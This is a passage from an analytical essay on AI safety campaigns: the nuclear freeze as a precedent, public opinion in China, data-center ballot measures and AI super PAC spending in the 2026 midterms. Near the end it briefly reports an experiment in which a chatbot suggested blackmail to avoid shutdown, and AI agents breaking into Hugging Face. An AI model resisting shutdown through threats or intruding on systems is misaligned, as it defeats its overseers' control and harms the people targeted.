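The most popular demand, that a human make the final decision before any use of lethal force, might also change very little. About eight in ten Americans want this, but Hegseth told the Senate in May that humans already make that decision. Mother Jones argues that the danger lies in systems that recommend targets too quickly for people to check them properly. A law requiring a human to approve each strike would satisfy most of the public without slowing those systems. To address the danger, a campaign would have to ask for something less familiar, such as a minimum review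 time or an independent record of mistakes.

### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s, American campaigners won majority support for a freeze on nuclear weapons, a demand that challenged their government. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, several peace groups were already calling in 1979 for the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a young defense researcher, persuaded them to ask the Soviet Union to stop too. She predicted that "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you".

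Under the nuclear freeze proposal, the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with verification. In the fall of 1982, voters approved it in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. New Jersey's ballot question, reprinted in *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, was for a "mutual" freeze and passed in every county. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent, with 20 percent opposed.

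A mutual freeze addressed the fear that the other side would race ahead, the same fear that supporters of the race frame now raise about China. It was also easy to explain. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012), an opinion piece, sums it up as "We stop where we are -- together." The freeze also gave peace groups that disagreed about the cause of the danger a remedy they could all support. These are plausible reasons for the campaign's popularity, but the polls do not show how much each one mattered.

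President Ronald Reagan responded with a counter-frame, saying that people who wanted "the weakening of America" were manipulating honest citizens, and later that "foreign agents" had helped start the campaign. A declassified Federal Bureau of Investigation report confirmed that there was no evidence of Soviet control. Average support for the freeze was almost the same in 1983 as in 1982, so Reagan's accusations do not seem to have turned the public against it.

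The House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, but the Republican Senate defeated one. The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election easily and his administration never negotiated a freeze. Many people who supported the freeze must have voted for him, presumably because other issues mattered more to them.

Entman and Rojecki (1993) argue in *Freezing out the public* that news coverage helped keep the public quiet, and even supportive, while the government pursued a policy that a stable majority opposed. Rojecki's dissertation, *Arms control movements and the media*, compared coverage of the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign with coverage of the campaign against nuclear testing from 1957 to 1963. In both periods, coverage followed the policy debate among elites, as Entman's later model of cascading activation would predict. Journalists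 in the 1980s were more likely to defer to experts, even those with a partisan interest. Both movements got their issues onto the political agenda but did not achieve their goals.

This research makes a good case that popular support is not enough to control how the press presents an issue. It is harder to show that different coverage would have produced a freeze, because the campaign also faced a hostile president and Senate.

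Wittner thinks the campaign achieved more than it seemed to. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The following year he told his secretary of state that he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, met peace movement leaders and said such groups had influenced his thinking. By the early 1990s, the two countries had made large cuts in their arsenals.

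The timing suggests that the campaign changed what Reagan said. Its role in the later treaties is less certain, because the Soviet Union also had economic reasons to cut military spending, and Reagan might have made agreements with Gorbachev anyway. Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, clearly sympathizes with it.

The closest modern parallel is a proposed treaty banning autonomous weapons. It would create an international agency to enforce the ban, which the US government opposed. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, majorities of both parties favored the treaty, and overall support was 74 percent, down from 81 percent in 2024. At least 60 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. Many people therefore supported the treaty even though they took that risk seriously.

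A mutual halt to advanced AI would be harder to win than the nuclear freeze. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can find out what a data center is doing. And private companies build most of the technology, so campaigners would have to overcome both the government and an industry with a lot to lose.

### What people can say in China

An American campaign can accuse the president of endangering the country. In China, people who discuss AI safety in public largely have to use official language, including the broad term *anquan*. A researcher there can ask the state to protect people from fraud or faulty products, because the state already claims to do so. Campaigning against the state's own use of AI is far riskier.

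Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied millions of Chinese social media posts for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). Censors left up much harsh criticism of officials, but removed posts that could bring people together for collective action, even when those posts supported the government. By that standard, censors might leave up a complaint about a dangerous chatbot but would remove a call to protest about it. The government has tightened its control since then, so censors may now allow less.

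Chinese people can change their minds about surveillance when they learn more about it. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports an experiment with university students on the government's programs for rating people's conduct. Students who learned that the state could use these programs for repression supported them less. Telling students that the programs helped maintain social order did not increase support. Approval of such programs may therefore depend partly on what the state keeps out of the news.

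Polls are also hard to interpret. Atlantic Council's *The Anthropic standoff reveals a larger crisis of trust over AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 75 to 80 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. Fear of the authorities probably does not explain most of this optimism, because Indonesia is a democracy and its people gave similar answers. But the survey question did not cover police surveillance, and people who like AI products can still object to police using AI to watch them.

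People may also hide their views on more sensitive subjects. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick used list experiments, in which each person sees several statements and reports only how many she agrees with. Half the participants, chosen at random, also see a sensitive statement. If they agree with 2.6 statements on average and the other half agree with 2.0, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has had to admit it. When the researchers asked directly, more than 90 percent expressed support for the Chinese Communist Party, compared with between 50 and 70 percent in the list experiments.

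A lack of public opposition to state surveillance in China is poor evidence that people accept it. They may approve of it, know little about it or be afraid to object, and censors may have removed objections. A list experiment that included the statement "The police should not use AI to monitor ordinary people" would give a better estimate of opposition, though researchers in China might not get permission to run it.

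## What have campaigns achieved with these messages?

Campaigners who warn of human extinction have gained millions of views, many signatures and the support of some politicians, but no government has stopped the work they object to. People who oppose data centers have changed local laws in dozens of places, mostly without mentioning extinction.

### Legislators, creators and marchers

ControlAI, a British non-profit, warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity and asks for binding limits on the most powerful systems. Its small staff took this message directly to legislators, and more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties have publicly backed its campaign. That is a good result for a warning that came last in both studies of what moves the public. It may help that legislators who agree to a briefing have time to hear the whole argument and ask questions. But politicians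 risk little by backing a campaign, and Britain still has no law written for the most powerful AI systems.

ControlAI reaches the public by paying people who already have an audience. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views combined in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, YouTube star Hank Green's science series, which drew 1.8 million.

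Nobody has published measurements of those viewers' beliefs before and after watching. Some probably clicked away within seconds, and others may have enjoyed the video without being persuaded. Green himself said he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing view seriously.

Other groups are paying for similar work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, has funded 30 media projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley trained about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required that 60 percent of their output in that time deal with AI's effects on society. One of the creators, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and jobs, and her audience is about 70 percent women. She may reach people whom the movement's usual speakers don't, but with a different message.

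About 300 people came to PauseAI's London protest in February 2026, its largest up to then. More than twice as many signed up to volunteer in the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Filling in a form is easier than marching, but the difference suggests that recruitment depends heavily on events the group doesn't control.

FLI's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. Because anyone could sign online, the total measures how many supporters FLI could reach rather than what the public thinks. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed a superintelligence ban in Congress,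 but he might well have done so without the statement, and AI companies have carried on trying to develop superintelligence.

### Data centers on the ballot

Opponents of data centers have won more concrete results. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Alex Lundry, who built an online tracker of the votes, counts 47 measures, of which opponents won 46. Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) reports that the side favoring restrictions won 73 percent of about 260,000 ballots.

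In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and voters overturned the decision with about 80 percent of the vote, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five other Ohio communities that approved complete bans and four that banned only data centers using more than 25 megawatts.

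Measures usually reach the ballot where people are already angry, so these places are not a random sample of the country. But opposition is widespread. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76 percent of voters in an NBC News exit poll said they would oppose a new data center in their own community.

Lundry also thinks the words on the ballot mattered. The side favoring restrictions averaged 76 percent in the 38 measures that used the term "data center" and 64 percent in the nine that didn't. That side lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, whose measure was one of the nine. About 75 percent of voters there rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Excluding Harwood, a town of 430 voters, raises the 64 percent average to about 69 percent and narrows the gap from 12 points to about 7. The measures also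 differed in what they would do, and nobody assigned the wording at random, so the wording may not explain the remaining gap.

The opposition has influenced state politicians too. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development". As the backlash grew, he said Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centers. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who said the pause was "in name only", defeated Abbott in November.

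None of this limits what a company does with its computers. The National Law Review, which writes for developers and investors, adds that state law often protects projects that already have approval, and that a shortage of new sites could let existing data centers charge higher rents. A ban can also send construction elsewhere. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* mentions a $15 billion expansion that Google announced in Malaysia. People who want to slow AI development have therefore gained less than one would expect from the vote totals.

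### Advertisements that left out AI

Two rival AI-focused networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, put money into the same midterms. The spending figures and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
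|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, at the federal level only | Stricter regulation, including state laws |
| Backers | Investor Marc Andreessen, OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

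Most voters who saw the advertisements would not have known that they concerned AI. Leading the Future planned from the start to talk about subjects such as the economy and immigration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The crypto industry had used the same approach two years earlier. Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) describes an advertisement that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement came closest to AI when it praised his support for investing in Texas technology to "defeat China".

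The safety side did much the same. A network backed by Anthropic spent more than $950,000 supporting Celeste Maloy, a Republican in Utah. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes an advertisement for her that relied on praise from President Trump.

The large exception was the Democratic primary in Manhattan, where the candidates included Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to disclose their safety plans and report incidents. Public First ran an advertisement praising him for seeing "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and for holding big tech accountable. Leading the Future's side tied Bores to the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" It didn't defend unregulated AI.

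Bores lost, but his defeat is poor evidence that voters rejected AI safety, because both sides' advertisements had treated it as a good thing. Voters could have believed the attack on his character or preferred another candidate. In Colorado, Manny Rutinel made his record of regulating AI central to his campaign for Congress and unseated a Republican.

Leading the Future also lost some support because of its victory over Bores. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after an outcry from OpenAI's employees. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him that the groups had realized how unpopular AI was. The groups may also have preferred safe seats because a small donation to a certain winner earns goodwill and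 improves a group's record, which makes the 41 wins out of 48 less impressive.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the crypto and AI groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races. This widely reported total needs similar care because more than $64 million of it was crypto money in a single contest, the Ohio Senate race.

Candidates backed by this money also did not always agree with the funders. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

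### Was it an AI election?

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and many of them had campaigned against data centers or technology companies. Polls disagree about how much this mattered. In the NBC exit poll, 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Yet when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last at 1 percent (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

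Both results can be true, because people who rate issues one at a time can call several of them crucial. Cygnal's respondents still put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. AI may have decided few votes and still given the winners a popular policy to pursue in office.

The vote itself is hard to interpret because, as Nazzaro and Frazin report, voters' top concerns were the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) notes that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to the AI industry. But Republicans in Congress were, on average, fairly favorable to data centers, so many who kept their seats probably had similar records. Showing that favoring the industry lost Republicans votes would require comparing those who were defeated with those who were reelected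 in equally competitive districts.

An August survey is somewhat better evidence. Its researchers reported in Talking Points Memo that opponents of data centers preferred the Democratic candidate for the House by 48 percent to 25. The link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey cannot rule out that people who had already decided to vote Democratic adopted their candidate's view of data centers. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed a data center in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

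Groups with a stake in the issue have drawn more confident conclusions. *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that an exit poll commissioned by the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among voters in battleground races. That advantage does not show that the issue won them votes.

Lundry thinks people voted on the cost of living, and that data centers were the visible part of it. The advertisements in South Carolina fit his account. Annie Andrews attacked the Republican senator as "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about the president's data center than about living costs. Andrews won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. However, far more people in the August survey mentioned the environment than their bills. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, heard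 a vaguer concern from voters, that the world was changing too fast and slipping out of their control.

### Sanders and Bannon on the same side

In 2026, Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed a declaration on AI policy. Labor unions and a conservative think tank also signed it. Its headings included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies".

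Sanders has spent his career attacking billionaires, and some Republicans now share that opponent and use similar language. Brendan Steinhauser, who once ran a Republican senator's campaign and now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers had come to symbolize the corruption of "Big Tech oligarchs". But according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its worst fears.

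People with very different politics can also share the broad value that humans, rather than machines or a handful of executives, should decide how society works. But "humans in charge" could mean unions, Congress, the nation or the family, and the signatories would not all choose the same one.

An alliance like this is better suited to blocking proposals than to writing laws. Its members could all vote against a law that shields AI companies, each for their own reasons. But writing a law means deciding which agency enforces it and how much power that agency has, and a socialist and an anti-government conservative are likely to disagree about that. Sanders has already responded to the local votes by calling for a national ban on data centers, which would take the decision away from the towns.

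A single simple demand may unite people who disagree on other issues, as the nuclear freeze did for divided peace groups. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence also made just one demand, and both Steve Bannon and a former Obama adviser signed it.

### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to lead with jobs and children, because those subjects move people. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued instead, in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so plainly. He thinks listeners notice when a speaker seems embarrassed by the claim and take it less seriously.

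Soares's position is clearly more honest. A campaigner who worries about both children and extinction does nothing wrong by starting with children. But if she cares about chatbots mainly as a route to controls on superintelligence and doesn't say so, parents who joined her campaign could reasonably feel used. The super PACs disclosed even less, since a voter who liked Maloy's loyalty to Trump had no way of knowing that the advertisement was meant to influence AI policy.

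Messages about extinction aren't necessarily honest. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI risk, made one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. He then changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and it reached 10 million views. Campaigners can also sincerely believe in a danger and still overstate how certain it is. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that the human species is in imminent danger.

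It is less clear that concern about near harms produces support for safeguards on the most advanced systems. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, criticism of AI's electricity use made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, so concern about one harm does create some general suspicion of AI. The ballot measures provide no evidence that this suspicion leads to laws on advanced systems. Voters restricted data centers, and those restrictions will stay the same however dangerous the AI inside them becomes.

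Britain's Online Safety Act is a more hopeful case. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of online material about self-harm, and her father's campaign helped build support for the act. Ministers have since moved to bring AI chatbots under it. The act has grown beyond the harm that prompted it, but it still deals with what people encounter online, not with whether AI systems could escape their developers' control.

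Politicians can make the connection even if voters don't. Maloy has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, although her advertisement had nothing to do with those risks. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat and one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promises both to regulate chatbots and to set technical standards for generative AI. Campaigners who can reach politicians like these may need a popular near-term issue only to get the right candidate elected. But a politician elected this way has no mandate for the stricter safeguards and may drop them when companies object.

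Soares avoids this problem because his remedy matches the danger he describes. ControlAI's success with legislators gives him some support, while the tests on the public support Trippenbach and colleagues, so each could be right about a different audience. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, combined the two approaches on election night, when he said that technology titans "build bunkers" while warning of human extinction. His sentence includes both a culprit and the full danger, but nobody has tested whether the combination works better than either approach alone.

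Either approach could tie AI safety to one party. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (favorable) and found the parties' averages close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A campaign that leads with data centers therefore emphasizes the subject that most divides lawmakers, even though voters in both parties dislike having one nearby. Child safety looks less risky, since voters in both parties favor making companies liable for harm to children.

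Warnings of extinction also risk making AI safety a partisan issue. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says politicians now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, which distracts from AI's effects on civil rights. A partisan split makes laws harder to pass because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. This helps groups that want few rules, since they only have to stop a bill.

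### Does fear make bad law?

Critics of safety campaigns often call them a "technopanic". The American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularized the charge in 2013. He argued that people exaggerate the dangers of new technology, that politicians respond with restrictions, and that society then loses benefits it never sees.

In 2024, the World Economic Forum called AI-powered misinformation the world's greatest short-term threat, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found no serious disruption from it in that year's elections or in the 2026 midterms. Some of the new local laws look crude. Critics say the 25-megawatt limit has no clear technical basis, is hard to measure and relies on outdated figures for the size of data centers.

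Fear could lead to violence as well as clumsy rules. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others in the industry blamed the language of "doomers". An online account in the suspect's name had discussed Soares and Yudkowsky's book. We can't tell from one attack what caused it, and most people who hear the warning do nothing violent. But campaigners who say that everyone will die have a strong reason to condemn violence at the same time.

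Defenders of the warnings can reply that a false alarm about elections is weak evidence about whether AI could escape control. The alarm may also have been partly justified, because AI companies set up "war rooms" against election disinformation, and when a precaution works, the original fear looks unfounded. The agents also really did break into Hugging Face. The 180-day pause on construction that Maine towns approved is not a panicked response, since it gives officials time to write a better rule.

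The technopanic charge is most useful against particular remedies. It gives campaigners a reason to ask whether a power limit has a technical basis, or whether a national ban would just move construction abroad. It is weaker as an argument for waiting, because legislators who do nothing until a disaster will have to write the law quickly, while the public is most frightened.
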